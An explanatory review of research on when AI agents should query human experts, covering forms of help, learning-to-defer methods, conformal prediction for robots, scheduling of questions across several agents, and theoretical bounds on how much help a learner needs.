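# When AI systems ask people for help: querying experts, learning from their answers, and the limits of human oversight

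## Why an AI system asks a person for help, and what kinds of help there are

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as writing a program or booking a trip. Agents often cannot finish a job properly alone, and then they can guess, stop or ask a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent building the checkout for a company's online shop. A customer may hold both a coupon and a loyalty discount, and the agent's instructions don't specify whether the two combine, so the agent pauses and asks the person who assigned the work. If no document records the company's rule, only someone at the company can supply it. A wrong guess could produce code that runs without error but charges customers the wrong price.

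Such a request for help is called a query, and the person who receives it is called the expert. The expert only has to have something the agent needs. The manager who knows the discount rule counts as an expert, even if they cannot read code.

### Three reasons for asking

The checkout agent asks for help because it lacks a piece of information. It could instead ask because it lacks the skill to write the payment code, or because it has no authority to set the shop's discount policy, even with the skill and all the facts. The agent stops and asks in all three cases, but each requires a different remedy.

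Missing information takes several forms. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a set of programming and database tasks with necessary details removed or obscured, and called each gap a blocker. Some tasks lack a value, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no limit for what counts as quick. Others contain a phrase with several reasonable readings, such as "countries in the Middle East", or conflicting instructions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south. An agent cannot work out which limit the requester had in mind by being better at programming. Leading models solved most of the tasks when given every detail, but few when they had to notice the gap and ask. Once someone answers, often in a single sentence, the agent can carry on alone.

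An agent can fill many gaps in its information without asking a person. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a purchasing agent lacks a specification that may be in the records of earlier orders. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar case. An agent is filing travel receipts when a company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, but the agent does not know the cap. The figure may be in the expense policy on the company's shared drive. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can research from questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle", and treats telling them apart as one of the harder problems in building agents.

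An agent that lacks skill needs a different kind of help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has mastered its training tasks and then meets unfamiliar ones. No single fact would solve this problem, so someone has to do the difficult part or teach the agent to do it. In the paper's set-up, the agent can hand control to a more capable expert, for instance while steering a video-game character or a robot, and take it back once the difficult part is over. It matters little who the expert is, so long as they are competent, and the expert may itself be an AI system. By contrast, only the people who know the discount rule can pass it on.

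An agent that has the facts and skill to act may still need to ask a person because the decision is not its to make. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can compose a valid request to a broker but is not permitted to place orders. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions. The agent may well be right, but the company would probably want a person to approve the cancellations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent to keep to the scope it has agreed with the user, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked to book a business trip to London first lists its assumptions, including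 a budget of $4,000, and waits for the user to confirm them.

In this case, the agent needs approval from someone entitled to give it. An outside consultant may know more about software costs than anyone at the company and still have no power to cancel a subscription. As an agent becomes more skilled, it needs fewer takeovers, but its need for approval does not shrink.

The same question can fall into different categories. The checkout agent's question about discounts is a request for a fact if the shop already has a rule on them. If nobody has decided the matter, the agent is asking someone to make policy, and the programmer it asks may have to pass the question on.

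### Forms of help

Help comes in at least six forms, which make very different demands on the person who gives it. The examples in the table are all about the checkout.

| Form of help | What the expert does | What it demands of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | States that the coupon and the discount do not combine | Knowledge of the rule, and time to read the question |
| Demonstration | Writes a discount calculation for the agent to imitate | The ability to do the whole task well |
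| Correction | Rewrites the faulty line in the agent's code | Finding the fault and knowing something better |
| Hint | Points to the refund code, which already handles discounts | A sense of where the agent is stuck |
| Judgement of finished work | Accepts or rejects the checkout, or picks the better of two versions | The ability to recognise good work |
| Takeover | Writes the discount code, then hands the task back | Skill, and time to absorb the state of the work |

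*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections by their starting point. A demonstration does not depend on anything the agent has tried, and researchers generally assume that it shows the best behaviour by the expert's own standards. A correction starts from the agent's imperfect attempt and only has to improve it. If ξ is a stretch of the agent's behaviour and Δξ is the expert's change to it, then ξ + Δξ must be better than ξ. An expert who could never perform the task ideally can therefore still give a useful correction. Corrections can also be physical, such as pushing a robot's arm into the right position.

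Judging an agent's actions demands even less of the expert. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, describes evaluative feedback, or critique, as an assessment of the quality of the agent's actions. The expert does not have to name a better action, so people who could not do the task themselves can still help. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), another survey, notes that someone who finds a task too difficult to demonstrate typically still knows what good behaviour looks like. Ratings can also let an agent keep improving beyond the demonstrator's performance, which is all it has to copy if it only imitates.

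Takeover is a case of deferral, which means handing the whole decision to the expert. After an answer or a hint, the agent still decides what to do, combining the expert's input with what it has already learned. Deferral protects against the agent's poor judgement, but the expert's decision won't use anything helpful the agent has learned about the task unless that information reaches the expert too.

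### When judging is easier than doing, and when it is harder

Much of the hope for human oversight of AI rests on people being able to check work they could not produce. This is clearly possible for some tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check once the grid is full.

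A much harder example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture was that such a map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao explained how to check it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). One computes the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then applies the map to the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not reversible. Tao called this "an extremely quick verification", but thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map. Monash Lens observed in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is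 false thanx’* that the whole formula fits into one social media post, and its brevity made it easy for other mathematicians to confirm.

Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is a new diet: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Peer review now has a version of this problem. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who chair a large machine-learning conference, write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a mass of submissions that do not necessarily advance the field is burdening reviewers, and that generative AI has made this worse. For some tasks, doing and checking take about equal effort. Following someone else's data-processing program closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one, and in that case an expert who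 reviews an agent's work saves no time.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests does the same for code. The shop's manager could write down five sample baskets with the correct price for each, and anyone could then check the discount code against them in seconds. But the manager has to know the right prices first, so the check still depends on the expert's knowledge, supplied in advance.

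### Help during training and help during use

The timing of help matters as much as its form. During training, developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so help given at this stage changes the system itself and can affect tasks on which nobody gave feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. People give feedback on what an agent does, developers use that feedback to fit a reward model (a program that estimates how good people would find a given behaviour), and further training steers the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. For language models, the feedback is most often a choice between two outputs, which Metz and colleagues consider a very limited way for people to express what they know.

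An answer given during use normally has a much smaller effect on the system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that insert a person's corrections into the agent's context, the text the model is currently working from. The agent can revise its plan, but its parameters don't change. The checkout agent that learns the discount rule will build the checkout correctly, but a new agent may ask the same manager the same question a month later unless someone has stored the rule where agents can find it.

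Training and use can overlap. Metz and colleagues imagine a household robot that gets general training in simulation, then has to learn where its owners keep things once it is in their home. Developers can also train a system to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for relevant questions that resolved blockers, and the model then asked better questions, including in a kind of task it had not been trained on. Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude, constructing ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. Danesh and colleagues study a harder case, in which the agent never interacts with an expert during training and has to work out during use when to ask one for help.

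### The cost of a query, calibration and simulated experts

Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons for an agent not to ask a person about everything: each question interrupts the person, answering takes their time, and asking delays the task. These problems matter more when several agents share one person's attention. Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty for help from the agent's reward on the task. For each step under the expert's control, the agent loses a fraction α of the average reward per step that the expert would earn working alone. There is no penalty when α is 0, and when α is 1, an agent that hands over the entire task scores about zero on average.

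The harm from asking too many questions is partly psychological. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic tells the model to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and lists needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault.

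An agent needs some measure of its own uncertainty to ask for help at the right moments. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 80 percent confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent turn to a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. An overconfident agent would seldom make an estimate that low, so it would seldom ask, even if it was often wrong. Even a well-calibrated agent may be 99 percent sure, and correct, that cancelling a subscription would save money, but lack the authority to cancel it. The guide therefore adds triggers that apply at any level of confidence, for irreversible actions and for spending above a set limit.

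Researchers rarely have people on hand to answer thousands of queries, so they often use a simulated expert, a program that answers in a person's place. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, a language model compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the program returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Simulated experts make tests cheap and repeatable, but they leave out much of what makes real experts difficult to work with, such as fatigue and resentment at repeated interruptions.

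### Three questions about relying on help

Anyone who builds or supervises such a system has to decide when it should ask, since never asking and asking constantly both cause problems. They also need to know how much help the agent needs before it can work alone, which depends on whether the help teaches it anything lasting, and when the expert's help stops being reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, but a person who approves nearly everything may no longer be reading them.

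Proofs give answers to these questions that hold in every case that fits their assumptions, but real people may not meet the assumptions about the expert. Tests measure what particular systems did under conditions the researchers chose. Field records cover real people doing real work, but they seldom show what would have happened if the agent had asked more or less.

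## Decision rules for when to ask

An agent deciding whether to ask weighs the mistakes it might make alone against the expert's time. The engineer C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957 and 1970 for systems that classify patterns such as printed characters. Chow let the system reject a pattern it was unsure of instead of labelling it. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, and the system is right with probability p, then labelling the pattern has an expected penalty of 1 − p. This is lower than the penalty for rejecting it when 1 − p is less than c. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the resulting rule: the system should predict only if it is at least 1 − c confident.

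### A worked example

A fixed price for rejection leaves no room for an expert who is sometimes wrong. Suppose the checkout agent is about to guess whether the coupon and the loyalty discount combine. A wrong guess costs the shop 100, a question costs 10 in the manager's time, and the manager gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the agent's guess is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

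- working alone: 100(1 − p)
- asking: 10 + 100 × 0.05 = 15

Asking is cheaper when 100(1 − p) is more than 15, or when p is below 0.85. More generally, if a mistake costs L, a question costs q and the expert is right with probability e, the agent should ask when p < e − q/L. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same form for the cost of deferring, a weight times the expert's error plus a fixed fee. If questions were free, the agent should ask whenever the manager was more likely to be right. If a mistake cost only 10, the threshold would fall below zero and the agent should never ask.

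The rule depends heavily on p. Suppose the agent believes its guess is 95 percent likely to be right, but such guesses are right only 70 percent of the time. It expects to lose 5 by working alone and 15 by asking, so it works alone. Its true expected loss is 30, twice the expected loss from asking. Over a thousand such decisions, it makes about 300 mistakes and loses about 30,000. If it had asked every time, it would have lost about 15,000, of which 10,000 is for the questions and about 5,000 is for the manager's errors.

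Underconfidence does less damage here than overconfidence. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.7 when it is really 0.95 asks needlessly and loses 15 instead of an average of 5. A needless question wastes at most 15 on average, but an overconfident agent whose guesses are always wrong loses 85 more than it would by asking. Some errors in p do no harm. An agent that estimates 0.95 when the truth is 0.86 is poorly calibrated but still right to work alone.

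### Learning to defer

The manager in this example is equally reliable on every question, but most experts are better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, accounted for this with a method they called learning to defer. In their example, a program checks patients for melanoma and can pass them to a doctor, who can run more tests. The program is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass those patients on. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. It should also pass on more cases of the illnesses that the doctor knows well. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same for every patient.

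Mozannar and Sontag showed that when asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best guess. One way to apply this rule is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict how likely the expert is to be right, and compare that probability with the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the classifier and the deferral rule should instead be trained together, because a classifier trained alone uses capacity on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

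They illustrate this with data from two groups, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. The classifier can only separate the two labels with a straight line. Training it alone to reduce average error over everyone probably produces a line that suits neither group. If training takes the expert into account, the classifier can fit the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert.

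To train both parts at once, they treat deferral as an extra label. A system that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output, "defer". For an image with correct label y, the training loss is

−log P(y) − [expert right] × log P(defer),

where P is the probability the system puts on each output and the bracket equals 1 if the expert labelled the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The system therefore always gains by favouring the correct class, and gains by favouring "defer" only on images the expert gets right. Suppose the likeliest class for some image has probability 0.6 and the expert is right with probability 0.9. The loss is smallest when the system puts 0.6/1.9, or about 0.32, on that class and 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, on deferring. "Defer" has the highest output, as the best rule requires.

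Joint training helped most when data were scarce. In one test, a simulated expert knew five of the ten image classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system and its expert got 70 percent of images right, compared with 62 percent for separately trained models. With the full set of 50,000 images, the advantage over separate training averaged about one percentage point across experts of varying skill.

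Another test used labels from real annotators to simulate the expert. The joint system reached 96.3 percent accuracy and the separately trained one 95.1 percent, but the joint system handed over 48 percent of the images and the separately trained one only 21 percent. At the prices in the checkout example, the joint system would cost about 854 per hundred images and the separately trained one about 696, so the less accurate system would be the better choice. Questions were free in this test, and training with a charge for each one might change that result.

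A system that specialises in this way depends on its expert. In the two-group example, the classifier would do badly on the larger group if the expert left or a less skilled one took over. The combination can also be less fair than either part. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system that flags offensive tweets, and compared its false-positive rates for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a separately trained system that divided the tweets between them. Their joint method did not reduce the gap significantly.

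### Asking for information instead of a decision

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much deferral can lose by leaving out what the system knows about a case. In its example, a model sees one feature of a patient, such as a summary of vital signs, and the expert sees another, such as the medical history the patient reported. Each feature is 0 or 1, and together they determine which of four labels is correct.

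| | Expert sees 0 | Expert sees 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees 0** | Label 0 | Label 2 |
| **Model sees 1** | Label 1 | Label 3 |

The model has only the row and the expert has only the column, so either one alone must guess between two labels and is right half the time. Deferring only changes which of them guesses, so no deferral rule can get more than 50 percent right. If the expert tells the model the column, the model is right every time. At the checkout example's prices, working alone would cost 50, deferring 60 and asking for the column 10, so an agent that could only defer would be right not to consult the expert.

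Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative Learning to Ask. It uses a standard model, which works alone, and an enriched model, which also receives input from the expert, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a statement of how unsure the expert is. For each case, the system estimates how much using the enriched model would reduce the expected loss. If it can consult the expert on at most 10 percent of cases, it chooses those with the largest estimated reductions and skips any where the input wouldn't help. Deferral is the special case in which the enriched model repeats the expert's answer.

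Learning to Ask had a smaller advantage on real medical images. Pugnana and colleagues tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. When the simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, Learning to Ask did no better than deferral. When the expert instead gave the share of physicians who had reported each condition, Learning to Ask was up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferral. That gain came when the system consulted the expert on 90 percent of images, and the system beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it consulted on at least 95 percent. The more detailed answers also combined several physicians' opinions, so part of the gain may have come from having more doctors.

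### Conformal prediction

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold for asking from a record of earlier cases, and its guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The basic procedure has six steps.

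1. The developers choose an acceptable failure rate, ε, and collect a calibration set, which is a sample of scenarios with the correct action labelled. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios.
2. For each scenario, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one as if answering a multiple-choice question, and the probability it puts on each option becomes that option's score.
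3. The program subtracts the correct option's score from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right action little weight.
4. The program sorts the 400 results from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (400 + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If ε is 15 percent, this is the 341st. Call its value q̂.
5. In a new scenario, the program keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

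If q̂ is 0.8, for instance, an option needs a score of at least 0.2 to stay. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.3, both stay, so the robot asks for help. If they score 0.85 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot goes ahead with it.

The remaining set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new scenario resembles the calibration scenarios, its result from step 3 is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 results, so the chance that it is no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. The person picks the right action whenever it is in the set, so the robot chooses correctly at least that often. Ren and colleagues also tighten the threshold so that the promised rate holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets the developers might draw.

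The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the scenarios, including the new one, would not change how probable they are. Ren and colleagues make the stronger assumption that all scenarios are independent draws from the same source. Moving a robot from the kitchen where it was calibrated to one with different objects and a different owner may violate either assumption. The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85 percent target by being almost always right about colours and often wrong about where its owner wants things placed.

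Plans with several steps break the independence assumption in another way, because each action affects what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and gives each one the lowest score among its correct steps.

In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, against a target of 85 percent, and asked for help in 67 percent. A simpler method, which added options until their scores summed to a chosen total, needed help in 81 percent of trials to choose equally well. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62 percent. With KnowNo, the robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not whether the robot can carry it out. In a second test, where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo met its target of 75 percent correct plans but asked at least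 one question in 92 percent of trials.

These questions are frequent partly because of the method. Under Chow's rule, a higher penalty for asking means fewer questions, but a KnowNo user sets only the failure rate and has to accept however many questions are needed to meet it. A weaker model has to ask more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options whatever they contained, the system still met its target in simulation but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

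Later work drops the calibration set and adjusts the agent's caution while the agent runs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises caution after each harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target even if conditions change. The method works only if the agent has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring, and if someone can tell after each action whether it did harm.

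### Whether help would change the answer

An agent can be very unsure of its answer and still gain nothing from asking, if the expert can't improve the answer. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) therefore replace confidence with the value of support, which is the probability that help would make the agent's output materially better. For questions with a checkable answer, this is the probability that help would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

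The agent aims to use help as rarely as possible while keeping its missed-support error below a chosen limit. This error is the share of cases the agent handled alone, out of all those where help would have improved the result. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold.

An agent that works alone never finds out what difference help would have made. The algorithm therefore has the agent ask for help in a small, random share of the cases that fall below the threshold. It gives these cases extra weight, because each stands in for many others in which the agent did not ask, and uses them to adjust the threshold and improve its estimates. The missed-support error then exceeds the limit by at most a margin that shrinks as cases where help was useful accumulate. This guarantee holds wherever the cases come from, but the random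 questions take up some of the expert's time.

Kiyani and colleagues tested three older models on medical diagnosis, questions about database tables, household planning and competition mathematics. They first let each model decide when to ask. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of model and task. The last column gives the error the model would have if it asked equally often but at random, calculated from how often it asked.

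| Model and task | Help would have improved the answer | Model asked | Useful help missed | Missed if asking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 17% | 28% | 71% | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, diagnosis | 20% | 54% | 28% | 46% |

In the first two rows, the models chose when to ask no better than chance. Gemini did better than chance in mathematics, but it asked about fifteen times as often as help would have made a difference. When the algorithm learned to predict the value of support from the text of each problem, it asked less often than the model did in all twelve combinations, while missing about the same share of useful help. Using the model's stated confidence as the estimate was unreliable and sometimes led to more questions than the model would have asked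 by itself.

No person answered any of these questions. In the mathematics task a stronger model gave the hints, and in the diagnosis task the help consisted of further facts about the patient from the dataset. The measure also doesn't penalize asking when help turns a right answer wrong. Qwen's accuracy in diagnosis was 37.4 percent alone and 36.9 percent with help, although help corrected 10.6 percent of its answers, so help must also have turned about 11 percent of answers from right to wrong.

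### Many agents sharing one person

So far, each question has carried a fixed penalty. When one person oversees several agents, each question also delays the other agents, so the penalty depends on which of them are waiting. Wang and colleagues model this for agents that each lack one piece of information, which may or may not be in the company's records.

Time is divided into short periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do work that does not depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question and withdraw it if a search succeeds before the person answers. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. Every unfinished task adds a delay penalty in each period, and searches, questions and answers each add their own penalties. The aim is to minimise the expected total penalty.

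Wang and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, a method that finds the best plan by working backwards. For every situation the agents could be in, it picks the action with the lowest immediate cost plus expected future cost. A task's situation consists of how much other work is left, how many searches have failed, and whether its question is unsent, waiting or settled. A single task might have 90 possible situations, but four such tasks have up to 90⁴, or about 66 million, so exact solutions are practical only for small groups.

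For one agent with no other work left, the best plan uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches. The first determines when the agent sends its question, and the second determines when it stops searching while it waits for the reply. Each failure makes it less likely that the records hold the answer. In one example, the answer is in the records with probability 0.6, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30 percent at first to 21 percent after one failure and about 4 percent after four. The penalty is 0.1 for a search, 1 for a period of delay and 1 for an answer, and the person is available half the time.

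When this agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. It should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The penalty no longer matters once the agent has asked, so while the question is pending, it should keep searching until five searches have failed, whatever the penalty was.

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. In another example, a single search is enough to establish whether the records contain the answer, and the odds that they do are even. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so it needs the person half the time. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. This plan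 is the most efficient, even though it raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. Asking few questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses people's time well.

The order in which the person should answer also depends on the whole group of tasks, so no score computed for each task separately can always give the right order. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first and let the search for A's answer continue, because it will probably succeed and free them for the third task.

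Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that solves the problem exactly for each task and each pair of tasks, then adds up the delays that the tasks in each pair cause each other. Across 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07 percent above the minimum, 18 percent below always asking, and 29 percent below searching once and then asking. Most of that benefit came from planning each task well, since a policy that did so but ignored the other tasks was only 1.2 percent above the minimum. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, saving 12 percent with 48 tasks.

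### What the rules take for granted

Someone has to supply the costs of questions and mistakes. If a question in the checkout example costs the manager 30 instead of 10, the threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.65, and an agent using the old figure will interrupt far too often. The cost of a mistake is often harder to estimate than the cost of a question, especially for irreversible actions. Wang and colleagues also assume that the controller has an accurate estimate of how often the person is available. When they gave it a figure that was too low by 0.2, the average loss stayed under 1 percent, but the worst-case cost was about 10 percent above the minimum.

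The agent also needs a usable confidence estimate. A poor estimate does less harm under conformal prediction than under Chow's rule, because it leads to more questions rather than more failures. But conformal prediction requires labelled cases that resemble the ones the agent will face. Kiyani and colleagues avoid that requirement by using some questions to find out whether help is useful.

The assumption about the expert may be the hardest to meet. If the manager is right 80 percent of the time instead of 95, the threshold should be 0.70. An agent that still uses 0.85, and whose own guess is right 80 percent of the time, will ask at an expected cost of 30 when working alone would have cost 20. Learning to defer estimates the expert's accuracy from past decisions, so the estimate will be out of date if the expert is tired today or someone else is on duty. KnowNo assumes that the person always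 picks the right action when it is on the list, and Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. An agent that doesn't know at the start how accurate it or its expert is has to find out as it works, which will take some queries that a better-informed agent would skip.

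## Proofs about how much help a learner needs

The number of queries a learner needs depends partly on whether it can choose what to ask. Suppose the manager of the online shop approves refunds up to a certain amount and refuses larger ones, but the agent doesn't know the amount. The agent could study the manager's decisions, called labels, on randomly selected requests. If the possible amounts are scaled to run from 0 to 1, then after 1,000 random labels the highest approved request and the lowest refused one will each lie about 0.001 from the cut-off on average.

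An agent that chooses its questions can get just as close with about ten. It asks about a refund of 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, halving the remaining range each time. After ten questions, the range is 1/1,024 of its original size. Each further decimal place of precision takes ten times as many random labels, but only three or four more chosen questions. Researchers call this active learning.

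Letting a learner choose its questions doesn't always reduce the number it needs. Sanjoy Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) gives a well-known example in which the cases lie on a circle and a straight line separates the two labels. If the line cuts off a sliver containing only a thousandth of the circle, nearly every question gets the same answer, and each of these answers rules out only one small stretch. About 1,000 slivers of that size fit around the circle without overlapping, so the learner may need about 1,000 questions to find the right one, roughly as many as if it asked about random cases. The refund agent would have the same trouble if the manager refused only amounts in one narrow range, perhaps because of a past fraud. Rare exceptions take many questions to find, and they may be the cases that matter most.

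The savings can be much larger when the agent is learning a whole task. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) compare earlier bounds for an agent learning to copy someone through a task of T steps with an error rate below ε. An agent that only watches needs on the order of T³/ε labels, while one that chooses when to ask needs about T log(T³/ε). Ignoring constants, for a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the agent that only watches needs 100 million labels and the one that asks needs about 1,800. The smaller figure requires the extra assumption that the demonstrator's behavior belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

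### Learners that may say "I don't know"

An agent at work usually can't choose its cases. If it handles refund requests, for example, it can decide only whether to ask about the current one. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied a strict version of this problem in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). For each case, their learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", and it sees the right answer only if it says "I don't know". It can do this only a limited number of times, and all its predictions must be accurate, except with a small probability that the designer sets in advance.

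A learner that starts with a finite list of N possible rules, one of which is true, can keep every rule that fits the answers so far. If the remaining rules all make the same prediction, the learner makes that prediction, which must be right. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", and the answer it receives eliminates at least one rule. It therefore needs at most N − 1 answers.

The learner may have to ask for help many times. Suppose the refund cut-off has 1,000 possible positions and the requests rise from the smallest amount, one position at a time. Each answer may then eliminate only one position, and the learner may have to ask 999 times. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules would make at most nine mistakes on any sequence, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. But that learner has to find out the right answer after every case, and it acts on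 its wrong answers. Nine such mistakes might matter if the learner were choosing drug doses, though they would hardly matter to a shop giving refunds.

### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are irreparable

Most theory of learning by trial and error assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. The usual measure of success is regret, which is how much less total reward the learner earns than a reference strategy, such as the best possible one. Theorists generally count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps. The average regret per step then shrinks towards zero, however bad the early mistakes were.

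The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without that assumption. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two environments that are identical except that the safe and fatal actions are swapped. Whatever the agent does, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

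Theorists usually avoid the problem by changing the conditions. Some reset the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. A third approach is to judge the agent only by how well it acts from the state it has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees of this sort eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

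The agent can resolve this deadlock by asking for help. In the mathematical papers, the expert is usually a mentor who shows the agent what they would do in the current situation. One query is enough to solve Heaven or Hell if the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven. Larger problems are harder because the agent has to recognise which situations call for a query without having seen the consequences of a mistake.

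### Earlier guarantees with a mentor

Kosoy proved one of the first results of this kind. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how its adviser behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to how likely each now seems, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If not, it lets the adviser choose. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of choosing the best action, but can otherwise perform quite poorly. The agent can still approach the best possible performance, because it learns from the adviser which actions are safe and from its own observations which are good.

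For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, the time-dependent part of the bound is about 32 delegations and a regret of about 32,000 out of a possible million. But the bound also grows with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it is at least a thousand times larger, so it guarantees nothing at that horizon. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

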